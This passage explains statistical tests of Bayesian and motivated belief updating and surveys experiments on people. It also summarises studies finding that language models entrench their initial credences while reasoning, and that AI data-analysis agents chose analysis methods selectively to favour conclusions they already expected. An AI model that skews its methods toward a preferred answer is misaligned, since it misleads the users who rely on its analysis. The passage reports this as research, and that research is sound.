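Augenblick and Rabin then work out how four common errors affect the comparison. In their model, a person gives too much or too little weight to either the prior or the new evidence. They treat confirmation bias as giving the prior too much weight and base-rate neglect as giving it too little.

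| Error | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction | Movement compared with a Bayesian's | Certainty gained compared with a Bayesian's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction to evidence | Too high | More | More |
| Base-rate neglect | Too high | More | Less |
| Underreaction to evidence | Too low | Less | Less |
| Confirmation bias | Too low | Less | More |

With a single piece of evidence, the first comparison gives this result however strong the error is. Over a long series of signals, base-rate neglect and confirmation bias have these effects only if they are strong enough. The last two columns would separate all four errors, but using them requires knowing what a Bayesian would have believed, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. Without that knowledge, too little movement could mean either confirmation bias or underreaction.

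### Reading Clara's log

Clara's credence rose by 10 points three times and then by 5, so her movement is 3 × 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0325. Her uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.0475, a reduction of 0.1925, which is almost six times what we would expect from her movement.

An innocent process could easily have produced this log, even if her friend feels vindicated by it. Suppose something could go wrong each week that would rule out a kitchen by Christmas, and so far nothing has. A good first week raises Clara's credence from 60% to 70%, and a bad one would have dropped it to zero. For her expected credence to stay at 60%, the chance of a good week must be 60/70. The chances for the next three weeks are 70/80, 80/90 and 90/95, and multiplying all four gives 60/95, or 63%. A perfect Bayesian would write exactly Clara's log nearly two times in three. In the other cases her credence would fall to zero,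 and those large movements would bring the average movement up to where it should be.

Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, in which a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe. They prove that you can't tell from a single log of a person's credence that the person isn't Bayesian, however little the credence moves on the way to certainty.

The friend could learn more from many logs like Clara's than from one. A Bayesian who starts at 60% has at most a 60/95 chance of reaching 95%, whatever form the evidence takes, by the same reasoning that limited Nadia's chance of reaching 90%. If Clara were a Bayesian and kept ten logs on unrelated questions, each starting at 60%, the probability that all ten would reach 95% would be at most about 1%. For twenty logs, it would be at most about 1 in 10,000. This calculation applies only if the friend sees every log she started, including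 any she abandoned when the evidence turned against her belief.

Too much movement can show up in a single log. For a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, movement averages 0.25. It can't reach 5 more than 5% of the time, because those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Someone who starts at 50% and swings back and forth between 30% and 70% passes 2.07 on the thirteenth swing, although no single swing would look strange.

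These cutoffs are very cautious because they allow for the worst case. For a collection of records, Augenblick and Rabin recommend calculating movement minus uncertainty reduction for every change and testing whether the average differs from zero. This test works poorly when there is little movement, because the sample may miss a few rare crashes. As a rule of thumb, they require a total movement of at least 3. If every log continues until the answer is known, it is enough for the starting uncertainties to add up to 3, which thirteen logs starting at 60% would achieve. If the logs stop early and all show as little movement as Clara's, the friend would need more than ninety.

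### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who estimated the probabilities of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their estimates as events unfolded. On average, their credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose credences moved more than other people's on one question tended to show the same pattern on other questions, which suggests that the statistic measures a fairly stable trait.

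They also examined a computer program that estimated the home team's chance of winning after each play of every baseball game from 2006 to 2010. Its probabilities moved slightly too little for the amount by which uncertainty fell. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, came closest to the Bayesian standard. After Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like noise from individual trades, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal.

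If people mostly used new evidence to confirm what they already believed, the forecasters should have revised their forecasts too little. On average they revised them too much, which fits overreaction or base-rate neglect better, though some may still have been stubborn. Most of them presumably also cared less about a foreign election than Clara does about her kitchen.

Excess movement doesn't rule out wishful thinking, though. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of a set of events she hopes for, but only half of them happen, and she doesn't revise her forecasts before learning the outcomes. The movement is 0.04 when an event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, an average of 0.34, while her uncertainty falls by only 0.16. Her inflated priors produce more than twice as much movement as they should. The same would happen if honest but misleading information had led her to 80%.

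### What distorts the movement test, and what it misses

Random errors in reporting always add movement. In one simulation, Augenblick and Rabin added enough noise to a Bayesian's credences that, when the true credence was 50%, 95% of reports fell within a band 10 points wide. Movement then exceeded uncertainty reduction by 2%. With a 20-point band, the excess was 8%. The band would have to be nearly 50 points wide to explain the forecasters' 20% excess, which seems far too much for careless reporting. Rounding has less predictable effects. When simulated Bayesians rounded to the nearest 5%, movement ranged from about 5% too much to just over 1% too little, depending on how accurate their signals were.

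The test can't detect an error in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, even though this violates conservation of expected evidence.

The test also handles steady drift towards one conclusion badly. When Ana took both silence and a reply as signs that her friend was avoiding her, her credence rose from 60% to an average of 73%. Movement minus uncertainty reduction averages 0.2 × (−0.13) = −0.026, so she appears to move too little. Had she started at 40% and drifted up to an average of 53%, the result would have been +0.026, and she would have appeared to move too much. In a collection with both kinds of case, these results would cancel out. An observer who knows what Ana wants or fears can check whether her average change in that direction is zero. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a test aimed at a particular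 conclusion may be better at catching motivated beliefs, but requires knowing that conclusion.

People can also pass the test while ignoring evidence. If Clara never opens the builder's emails, her credences may still behave like those of a Bayesian who gets no emails. But if she opens them all and disregards only the bad ones, her credences will drift upwards. So a person can neglect a source entirely and still pass, but not if they decide whether evidence counts after seeing which side it supports.

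Judging a record of someone's estimates of a quantity also requires knowing how uncertain they were. If Clara records only what she expects the kitchen to cost, and her estimate keeps jumping by $1,000, the friend can't say whether those jumps are too large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates, however erratic, can be highly probable for some Bayesian if the possible values are spread widely enough. The jumps may be balanced by a small chance of an enormous change that hasn't happened.

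To test estimates like these, the friend must know the variance Clara initially assigned to the cost, which takes the place of p(1 − p). If she expected $30,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000, the squared changes should add up to 9 million on average by the time she gets the final bill. Three jumps of $1,000 contribute only 3 million. The friend doesn't need this extra information for the probability of a single event, because a credence of 60% already determines the variance.

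### Predicting the change from the prior

A simpler test asks whether a person's starting credence predicts which way it will move. The observer collects many questions, plots each change in credence against the prior, and fits a straight line:

change = intercept + slope × prior

If people can't predict how their credences will change, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise compared with low ones, so people become surer of what they already believed, which is called entrenchment. A negative slope means that credences tend to move towards the middle.

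Suppose someone answers four sets of questions, starting at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and ends on average at 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. The changes are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, so the slope is 0.2, meaning that the average change rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the prior. This person would also fail the movement test, because they move too little for the certainty they gain. If all four credences instead rose by 5 points, the slope would be zero and the drift would appear only in the intercept, so an observer should check both the slope and the intercept.

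Random error in the first report makes the slope more negative, so it can hide entrenchment but can't easily create the appearance of it. If Clara's belief stays at 80% but she carelessly writes 90% in her first report, her next accurate report will look like a fall. If she first writes 70%, it will look like a rise.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this regression to language models and used the slope as the score. The prior was the credence expressed at the very start of a model's answer, and the posterior was the credence expressed at the end, after the model had reasoned at length or dealt with outside evidence. Because models' own statements of confidence are often unreliable, a second language model read the text and assigned each credence a number between 0 and 1. Results were consistent across the several models tried as judges.

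The questions came from three sources:

- forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events that took place after the models' training data ended
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post views they hold strongly and invite counterarguments
- papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, where the model had to judge from the abstract and the reviews whether the organisers would accept the paper

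He and colleagues tested models from several developers, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, which newer systems have since replaced. Some models reasoned alone, step by step, and others debated a copy of themselves. The instructions told them to stick to their initial view, told them to challenge it, or did neither. The researchers found positive slopes across models, subjects, ways of reasoning and instructions. GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning and the forecasting questions were among the most prone to entrenchment.

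A positive slope does not necessarily mean that the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a model starts at 60% on claims it leans towards and 40% on claims it leans against, and its reasoning moves these credences to 80% and 20%, which gives a very steep slope. If the favoured claims are true 80% of the time and the others 20%, the starting credences were too close to 50% and the reasoning improved them. If the rates are instead 60% and 40%, the starting credences were right and the reasoning made the model overconfident.

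The Brier score can distinguish these two cases. It is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true and 0 if not). In the timid case the score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, and in the other it worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. Where the outcomes were known, He and colleagues found that more entrenchment was associated with less accuracy. Timid starts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the pattern, although a correlation can't show which individual answers were entrenched.

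They also cite Molavi to support treating unpredictable updates as the defining feature of Bayesian rationality. But Molavi's theorem requires updates to be unpredictable only for people with correct beliefs about how their evidence arises. A reasoner who underrates good evidence, like Noor and Yang's student who suspected her adviser's feedback was no better than a coin toss, can have a positive slope and still follow Bayes' rule. And if Dorst is right about ambiguous evidence, some predictable changes are rational even without such a mistake. Accordingly, He and colleagues define entrenchment as a statistical pattern, which can have several causes.

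### Comparing credences with outcomes

Once the answers are known, an observer can check whether the person was calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims they gave a credence of 80% were true, and likewise for other credences. Calibration extends conservation of expected evidence to the last step of the record, from the final credence to the truth.

Suppose Clara has logged her credence in each of a hundred claims, and every log climbs from 60% to 95%. The movement test shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in her starting or final credences. If 95 of the claims prove true, her final credences were right and she started too low. If only 60 do, her starting credences were right and the increases were unwarranted.

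The movement test also shows the difference if each outcome is added to the end of its log as 0% or 100%. A Bayesian's movement would average 0.24. Clara's averages 0.08 if 95% of the claims are true and 0.395 if 60% are, so the same rising logs can indicate either too little movement or too much. If about 77% are true, her average is also 0.24 and she passes, because her starting beliefs were too low, her final beliefs were too high, and the two errors cancel out. A calibration check would catch both.

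A calibrated person may still be ignoring evidence. If 60% of local kitchens are finished on time, someone who gives every kitchen a 60% chance and never changes that estimate is perfectly calibrated. That person also passes the movement and regression tests, but learns nothing about any particular kitchen. Their Brier score would be 0.24, and anyone who used the available evidence well could do better.

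People can be calibrated at every stage and still update badly. Suppose a doctor starts at 50% on whether each patient has an infection and orders two independent tests, each right 80% of the time. After the first test, she says 80% or 20%. After the second, she ignores the first result and again says 80% or 20%. When she says 80%, the patient is infected 80% of the time. But two positive results should have taken her to 94%, and two conflicting ones to 50%. When she says 80% after the first test, her credence after the second averages 61%. The movement and regression tests would catch this, because she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain.

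Motivated errors can also cancel out in the totals. Suppose Clara assigns a probability of 80% to each of a hundred claims, half of which she hopes are true and half of which she dreads. If 70% of the hoped-for claims and 90% of the dreaded ones prove true, 80% are true overall and she looks well calibrated. Separating the two groups shows that she is too confident of good news and not confident enough of bad news. This isn't conclusive evidence of a motive, because the claims she hopes for may differ from the others in some way that makes them harder to judge.

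Measuring calibration also requires many claims whose answers become known. Clara will find out at Christmas whether she has a kitchen, but Ana may never learn why her friend didn't write back.

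## Experiments that separate motives from prior beliefs

A record like Clara's can show that a person is updating badly, but it rarely shows whether a motive is the cause. If Owen, who votes Republican, trusts a report on crime less than his sister Beth, who votes Democrat, he may be protecting his party, or he may trust different sources, as Druckman and McGrath argued about climate change. Researchers have recently developed three experimental designs to try to detect a motive without knowing people's priors or likelihoods.

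### A message that should change nothing

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message from either "True News", which always told the truth, or "Fake News", which always lied. A computer chose the source at random. The message said that the answer was higher or lower than the participant's guess, and participants estimated the probability that the message came from True News. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $10.

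Suppose Owen guesses 60 and thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower. True News sends "higher" only when the answer is higher, and Fake News sends it only when the answer is lower, so by Owen's own beliefs each had a 50% chance of sending it. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the same is true of "lower". Neither message should change the probability Owen gives to hearing from True News, whatever that probability was to begin with.

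The test also excludes most errors unrelated to motives. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 1 is zero, so giving evidence too much or too little weight makes no difference to Owen's conclusion. If he clings to his prior trust in the source, he will do so equally after either message.

Thaler analysed the answers of 897 people who passed attention checks and preferred one party to the other. On political questions, they thought a message that suited their own party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than one that suited the other party, and the odds they gave it were typically about 1.6 times as high. They rated welcome messages 3.7 points higher, and unwelcome ones 4.8 points lower, than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Thaler estimates that the gap between welcome and unwelcome messages was about 4 points for people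 who barely preferred one party and 14 points for the most extreme partisans.

Participants also trusted the messages too much in general. Thaler told a third of them that the two sources were equally likely, yet they put the chance that a message came from True News at 57% on average. They were about as trusting on neutral questions, so politics can't explain the excess trust. Comparing welcome messages with unwelcome ones cancels it out.

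The nine political topics were crime under Obama, upward mobility, racial discrimination in hiring, girls' and boys' maths grades, refugees and crime, climate science, gun control, the politics of journalists, and how well each party's supporters did in the experiment. The gap was statistically significant on eight of them. It also appeared when the message was about participants' own performance. In a replication a year later, the gap was 7.1 points on political questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Among the original questions, it was significant for climate change, race, refugees, gun laws and party performance, but not for crime, gender or the media.

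Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News by 6 points on political questions, but not on neutral ones. If Owen's guess is too high because he wants to think crime rose under Obama, True News will tell him the answer is lower, and Fake News will tell him it is higher, which he would rather hear.

The test assumes that people think the answer is equally likely to be above or below the guess they report. Suppose Owen guesses 60 but on reflection thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is higher. If he considers the two sources equally likely, he should put the probability that the message came from True News at 54.5% after "higher" and 45.5% after "lower", a gap of 9 points. So if people's first guesses were slightly less partisan than their considered views, perfect Bayesians could produce Thaler's result.

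Thaler considers this possibility and finds that people spent about 15 seconds on each message, whether it was welcome or unwelcome. The similar times don't rule it out, because people could think equally long about both kinds and drift towards their party's view each time, though that drift might also come from a motive. Thaler's data fit less well with the idea that people were only cheering for their side, because they would then have given a partisan guess at the start and had no reason to revise it. Half of the participants could change their guesses after the message, and they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party.

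### Good and bad news about oneself

An older approach is to compare how people respond to good and bad news about themselves. Beth takes an intelligence test and thinks there is a 50% chance that she scored in the top half. The experimenter then gives her a signal that she knows is right 75% of the time, so she should move to 75% if the news is good and to 25% if it is bad. If she moves further after good news than after bad news, we might suspect that she wants to be clever.

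These experiments have produced conflicting results. In Thaler's summary, Markus Möbius and colleagues, David Eil and Justin Rao, and Gary Charness and Chetan Dave all found that people respond more to good news than to bad news. Five other studies, including those by Alexander Coutts and Kai Barron, did not. Barron's study concerned money, so it doesn't show how people respond to news about their abilities.

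One likely reason for the conflict is that people tend to underreact to both good and bad news, which makes a difference between the two hard to see. If Beth gave all news a weight of 0.5, she would move to 63% after good news and 37% after bad news. If she gave good news a weight of 0.6 and bad news a weight of 0.4, she would move to 66% and 39%. The motive changes each answer by less than 3 points, while underreaction changes it by about 12. A small study could easily miss an effect this small, or find one by chance. In Thaler's test, a Bayesian has nothing to learn, so nobody can underreact.

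The results may also depend on who takes part and what the news is about. Thaler reports elsewhere that men tended to engage in motivated reasoning about their performance, while women, on average, updated as Bayesians. In another paper, Thaler found that optimism about the world had a negligible effect on nonpolitical questions. This fits Rigoli's view that wanting something to be true isn't enough to make people believe it. In Thaler's political questions, people had a party to side with, and the answer that suited their party was often the more pessimistic one.

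### Changing the order of the evidence

The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, because multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. This holds even if one piece of evidence changes the meaning of another. Suppose Beth is 50% sure that a ballot measure is good, and reads an article praising it. She thinks there is an even chance that the writer has studied the measure, in which case he is certainly right. Otherwise, he was equally likely to praise or condemn it, whether or not it is good. The article raises her belief to 75%. If she then learns that he has studied the measure, her belief rises to 100%, and if she learns that he hasn't, it returns to 50%. She would have reached the same belief if she had learned about the writer before reading the article.

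A motive can make the order of evidence affect what someone concludes. Suppose Owen is 50% sure that a measure is good. His party's support for it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an objection to it has a ratio of one half, so after learning of both he should be at 50%, whichever came first. But if he hears about his party's support first, he may dismiss the objection and end at 67%. If he reads the objection first, he doesn't yet know that it goes against his party, so he takes it seriously and ends at 50% after he learns of the party's support.

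Little and Nunnari tested for this difference in two experiments, each with 1,500 Americans who supported one of the two main parties. The first used six real ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could make it look like either party's cause without inventing anything. They did this by showing participants two politicians from one party who supported the measure and two from the other who opposed it. Participants also read a short passage for or against the measure, either before or after seeing the politicians.

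Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a measure if their own party appeared to support it than if the other party did. A favourable passage raised support by only about 5 points compared with an unfavourable one. Participants also rated passages that agreed with their initial view about 10 points more convincing, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many researchers would take these results as signs of motivated reasoning.

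But the order made no difference. The politicians' views had 0.8 points less influence when participants saw them first, which is within the range of chance, and the data rule out an increase in influence of more than about 1 point. Little and Nunnari also found no effect among strong partisans, and no sign that participants remembered a passage better when they already knew it supported their party's position. Participants may have followed their party simply because they thought it tended to support good policies.

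The result does not rule out partisan motives. Democrats who liked a measure already expected more of its supporters to be Democrats, so some participants may have guessed their party's position before seeing any names. The experiment also had to use measures on which the parties had no well-known position, and seeing four names on a screen may not give participants the kind of motive that people have after years of arguing about abortion.

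In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and assigned participants to write an argument for or against each of three measures. Participants earned a bonus for each argument that the researchers judged more persuasive than another participant's. Before writing each argument, they read four short pieces of information about the measure. Some knew which side they would argue before they read the information, while others found out only afterward.

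The side each participant argued was random, so it was no evidence about the measure, but it still affected how they said they would vote after writing. Among those who learned their side after reading, people who argued for a measure were 7.1 points more supportive than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was 11.8 points. The extra 4.7 points is nearly as large as the effect of replacing two of the four pieces of information with ones that favoured the measure.

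The first 7.1 points could have arisen without anyone misreading anything. A person who has just spent several minutes thinking of reasons for a measure will have more of them in mind, and may forget that they searched on only one side, as Nadia might have done when she chose which parent to ring. Participants might also have wanted to seem consistent with what they had written. Neither explanation accounts for the extra 4.7 points, because all the participants wrote an argument and read the same kind of material.

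Little and Nunnari asked for participants' views after each piece of information, which helps to show where the extra effect came from. While reading, people who knew they would argue for a measure became about 2 points more favourable to it relative to those who knew they would argue against it, which is around half of the order effect. Participants were also slightly more likely to use helpful information in their arguments if they had known it would be helpful when they read it. But the researchers chose these two analyses after seeing the data, and their planned test of memory found only small effects that could have been due to chance.

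It is also unclear whether these participants had a directional motive in Kunda's sense. They wanted to argue persuasively for their side, which could have led them to pay more attention to evidence supporting it without making them want it to be true. Little and Nunnari cite a 2025 experiment by Yunhao Zhang and David Rand in which paying people to attend to certain information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue. So the order effect shows that a person's goal can bias how they take in evidence, even if they don't care which conclusion is true.

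### Asking people how a fact would change their minds

In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) use people's own predictions as the standard for how much those people should update. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including climate change, gun control and taxes on the rich. Each participant answered questions on five of them.

On crime, for example, participants learned that the two largest cities with Democratic mayors had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in 2020, according to the FBI. They then guessed the rate for the two largest cities with Republican mayors. UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* gives the answer as 13.5. Lilley and Wheaton told one group this figure and asked whether Democratic mayors' policies cause crime. They asked a second group what its answer would be if the figure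 were 13.5, without saying whether that was the real figure. A control group gave its opinion without hearing the figure.

Across the nine issues, the opinions people said they would hold if the fact were true differed noticeably from the control group's. Similar people who learned that it was true gave nearly the same opinions as the control group. The gap between these two groups was statistically significant on five of the nine issues when each was analyzed separately.

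This design deals with one innocent explanation, that people distrust the source. The guess, the hypothesis and the fact all concerned what the same source reported, so anyone who distrusted the FBI could have said that its figure wouldn't affect them. But people may also overestimate how much a single statistic would change their view of crime, whether or not they like what it implies. The second group also considered three different figures for each issue, which may have encouraged them to give three different answers.

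The best evidence for a motive is that participants fell further short of the change they had predicted in their own opinions when a fact was unwelcome to their party. But Lilley and Wheaton counted a fact as unwelcome to the party whose typical guess was further from it, so unwelcome facts were also more surprising and called for bigger changes. If everyone makes only a third of the change they predict, people who expect a surprising fact to move them 0.6 points on a five-point scale will fall short by 0.4, while those who expect a less surprising fact to move them 0.15 points will fall short by only 0.1. Poor self-prediction could produce the same pattern without any motive.

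At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the second group the true figures and asked for their actual opinions. People largely kept to their predictions on the question they had already answered hypothetically, but on a closely related question they hadn't answered before, they fell short by almost as much as people who had made no predictions. A week later, much of the gap had returned even on the first question, though it was still smaller. Committing to an answer in advance may have made people more willing to accept the fact, or they may only have repeated their answers from a few minutes earlier.

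### Prior beliefs and motives in AI agents

Experimenters can also watch how a reasoner reaches a conclusion. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, did this with agents based on four language models, which analysed data by writing and running code. Yang kept the data the same but changed the labels. In a medical task, an agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The task called the exposure alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". Before the task, Yang asked each agent which of these it thought was most likely to cause the disease.

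Yang distinguishes three possible findings. If the labels change the conclusion at all, there is a framing effect. If the conclusion moves towards what the agent already believed, the effect is "prior-aligned", which is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. Yang calls it motivated reasoning only if the agent also searches for evidence or chooses its methods selectively to favour the conclusion it expected.

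The medical data let agents do this. The exposure was harmful, and an analysis that adjusted for the patients' earlier health would show the harm. An analysis that also adjusted for what happened after the exposure, such as follow-up visits, could hide it. Two other tasks, on election fraud and military forecasting, left similar room for judgment. In 1,800 runs across the three tasks, agents were most likely to answer yes when their priors favoured yes and least likely when their priors opposed it. The labels also changed how some agents worked, including how many analyses they ran and which statistical models they chose. This was clearest in the medical task.

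Yang considers the evidence for prior-aligned conclusions strong but the evidence for motivated reasoning only suggestive. In the terms used for people, the selective analysis is closer to confirmation bias, because it favoured what the agents already believed and Yang gave them no reason to want either answer. It would still be a fault, because a low prior for harm from a vaccine justifies a lower posterior but not a worse method of analysing the data. When Yang stated the aim of the medical analysis and the timing of the follow-up visits more explicitly, the labels had less effect but still made some difference.

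### How common motivated updating is

*Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) argues that most of the evidence against Bayesian belief formation is weak. The paper replies to a critic who had cited the backfire effect, in which contrary evidence makes people more confident of what they already believed. In the best-known case, a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, reading a correction made American conservatives more confident that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. But the result didn't recur in the researchers' second experiment. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for backfire on 52 political topics, with more than 10,000 participants, and found no cases.

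Tappin and Gadsby also point out that many studies measure how people rate evidence, not how they update on it. Bardolph and Coulson measured both in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (2017). They gave 124 students arguments about issues such as animal testing and assisted suicide. The students rated arguments more highly when they already agreed with them. But on average, their opinions moved toward the side whose arguments they had read, and didn't change after an even mix of arguments.

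Tappin and Gadsby acknowledge two limits to this defence. First, as with Clara's record, a pattern that fits Bayes' rule doesn't show that people follow it. Second, people might update correctly but choose their evidence in a biased way. None of the three designs for human participants would detect this bias, because the experimenters decided what everyone read. Thaler thinks there is more consistent evidence that motives affect what people remember and which information they avoid than that motives affect updating.

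Thaler's result is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule than the studies Tappin and Gadsby discuss, because under the rule the two messages should have nearly the same effect. Qiao's payment for one kind of urn also raised belief in that kind, though mainly among people who relied on a single model. Both effects were modest, but small distortions can matter a great deal when the evidence is weak. Suppose Owen wants a claim to be true, and this wish multiplies his odds on the claim by 1.25 each time he reads something about it. If he starts at 50% and reads one rigorous study that is 10 to 1 against the claim, he falls to 11%, close to the correct 9%. If he instead reads ten weak reports, each 1.2 to 1 against it, he rises to 60%, when he should have fallen to 14%.

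This may partly explain why Thaler found a partisan effect and Little and Nunnari did not. Thaler's participants had only their wishes to guide them, so even a slight wish could decide the answer, whereas Little and Nunnari's had real arguments to consider. Thaler also chose topics on which people already had political loyalties, while Little and Nunnari tried to create a partisan motive within a few minutes. Their result is good evidence that a party label doesn't automatically distort how people read about an unfamiliar policy, but it is weaker evidence about subjects that people have cared about for years.

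Conflict may trigger such motives. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which partisans normally accepted both welcome and unwelcome information. When they were made to feel hostile towards the other side, they became more dismissive of unwelcome information, and the two sides disagreed more after considering the same material. Hostility doesn't always have this effect. Tappin and Gadsby cite an earlier experiment in which threatening and insulting language did not make people's beliefs shift in the opposite direction to the evidence.

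Assigning people a side to argue had a clearer effect, even without a party label or an opponent in the room. Little and Nunnari therefore suspect that politicians, activists and others who spend much of their time arguing may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Nobody has yet tested this by running the experiment on politicians.

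## Whether skill at Bayesian reasoning protects against motivated reasoning

Little and Nunnari found that knowing which side you will have to argue can bias how you read the evidence. Skill with probabilities might protect people from this by helping them follow the evidence, or it might make them better at defending what they want to believe.

Suppose Maya teaches statistics and Tom has forgotten the statistics he learned. Both want stricter gun laws, and both read newspaper summaries of 100 studies. Fifty studies seem to favour stricter laws and fifty seem to count against them, but ten in each group actually show the opposite. Tom takes every summary at face value. He gets twenty studies wrong, but his mistakes cancel out, so he still reaches the correct total of fifty on each side. Maya could spot all twenty mistakes, but she only checks the studies she dislikes. She corrects the ten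 mistakes there, misses the other ten, and counts sixty studies for stricter laws and forty against.

Maya has made half as many mistakes as Tom, but she is more biased. If each study has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in one direction or the other, she would stay at 50% if she counted correctly, but with her count she reaches 97%. If she had checked every study, she would have made no mistakes and stayed at 50%. Researchers therefore need to measure bias separately from accuracy.

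### Knowledge and polarisation

In the United States, the people who know most about a subject often disagree most about it. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (2025) describes research in which more reflective liberals were more inclined to believe in the risks of climate change, while more reflective conservatives were less inclined to. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists similar findings about fracking, vaccines, evolution and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

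In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied how people's views changed as they read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants chose which arguments to read about one issue, and read arguments from both sides about the other. Those who did best in a quiz on political knowledge tended to end up with more extreme views than they started with. The 2025 review *From political to democratic sophistication* still cites this work as evidence that politically sophisticated people are prone to motivated reasoning.

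But as Tappin and colleagues point out, Taber and Lodge had no standard for how an unbiased person's views would have changed. This matters, Kahan (2016) explains in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, because someone who has already taken a study into account should not update on it again, and knowledgeable people are more likely to have heard the arguments before. If a well-read supporter of gun control already knows the main objections but not all the arguments in favour, she should become more extreme after reading both sides.

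### The skin-cream and gun-control tables

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, avoided part of this problem by asking a question with a correct answer. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment and asked what it showed. For some participants, the experiment tested a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
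|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream can still seem to work, because far more users got better (223) than got worse (75), and more users than non-users got better (223 versus 107). *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), which later reused these numbers, calls these two comparisons "garden paths" because both lead to the wrong answer.

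Other participants saw the same numbers, but labeled as counts of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns and where crime had then fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other. They also used nine questions to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

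Most people (59%) got the table wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream table whichever answer was correct, but on the gun ban table, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. In those cases, conservatives with seven correct answers on the numeracy test were an estimated 21 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than conservatives with three. For liberals, the difference was 32 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the differences were 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and could have been due to chance.

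Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy. They argue that numerate people accept the obvious answer if they like it and do the harder calculation only if they don't. Political differences were larger among numerate people because they were better than others at reading tables whose correct answer suited their politics. They were no worse than others at reading tables whose correct answer didn't.

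Among people with high numeracy, those who would welcome the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. The difference between these gaps, which measures the effect of numeracy, was 20 points with a margin of error of 16. The data were therefore consistent with anything from a very small effect (4 points) to a very large one (36 points).

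### What happened in the replications

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that replicated the result in Australia, six papers that failed to replicate it, and three with mixed results. Kahan and Peters had suggested that small or unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed would be suitable. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

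People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the answer suited their politics and by 11.0 points when it didn't. On gun control, the original topic, politics even made less difference among the more numerate half of participants (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although this contrast could have been due to chance.

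Numerate people made fewer mistakes, but across the five topics they favoured their own side neither more nor less than other people did.

Some of the bias may have come from people's beliefs about the policies. Suppose Tom thinks gun bans probably reduce crime and isn't sure he has read a table correctly. If he takes the table for a real study, his belief gives him some reason to expect it to show that they do. Stagnaro and colleagues checked for this by asking what people already believed. Those beliefs made a difference of about 6 points, but politics still made a difference of about 8.

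Yu and Opfer recruited 1,000 American adults online and found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their existing views on gun control, but not when they classified them by party and ideology. They registered their plan only after analysing data from the first 429 participants, so the gun-control result needs confirmation.

Both may depend on how hard the table is to read. Yu and Opfer also showed the numbers as shaded portions of two equally long lines, so people could see the proportions at a glance. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the tables, whether or not the answer suited people's politics.

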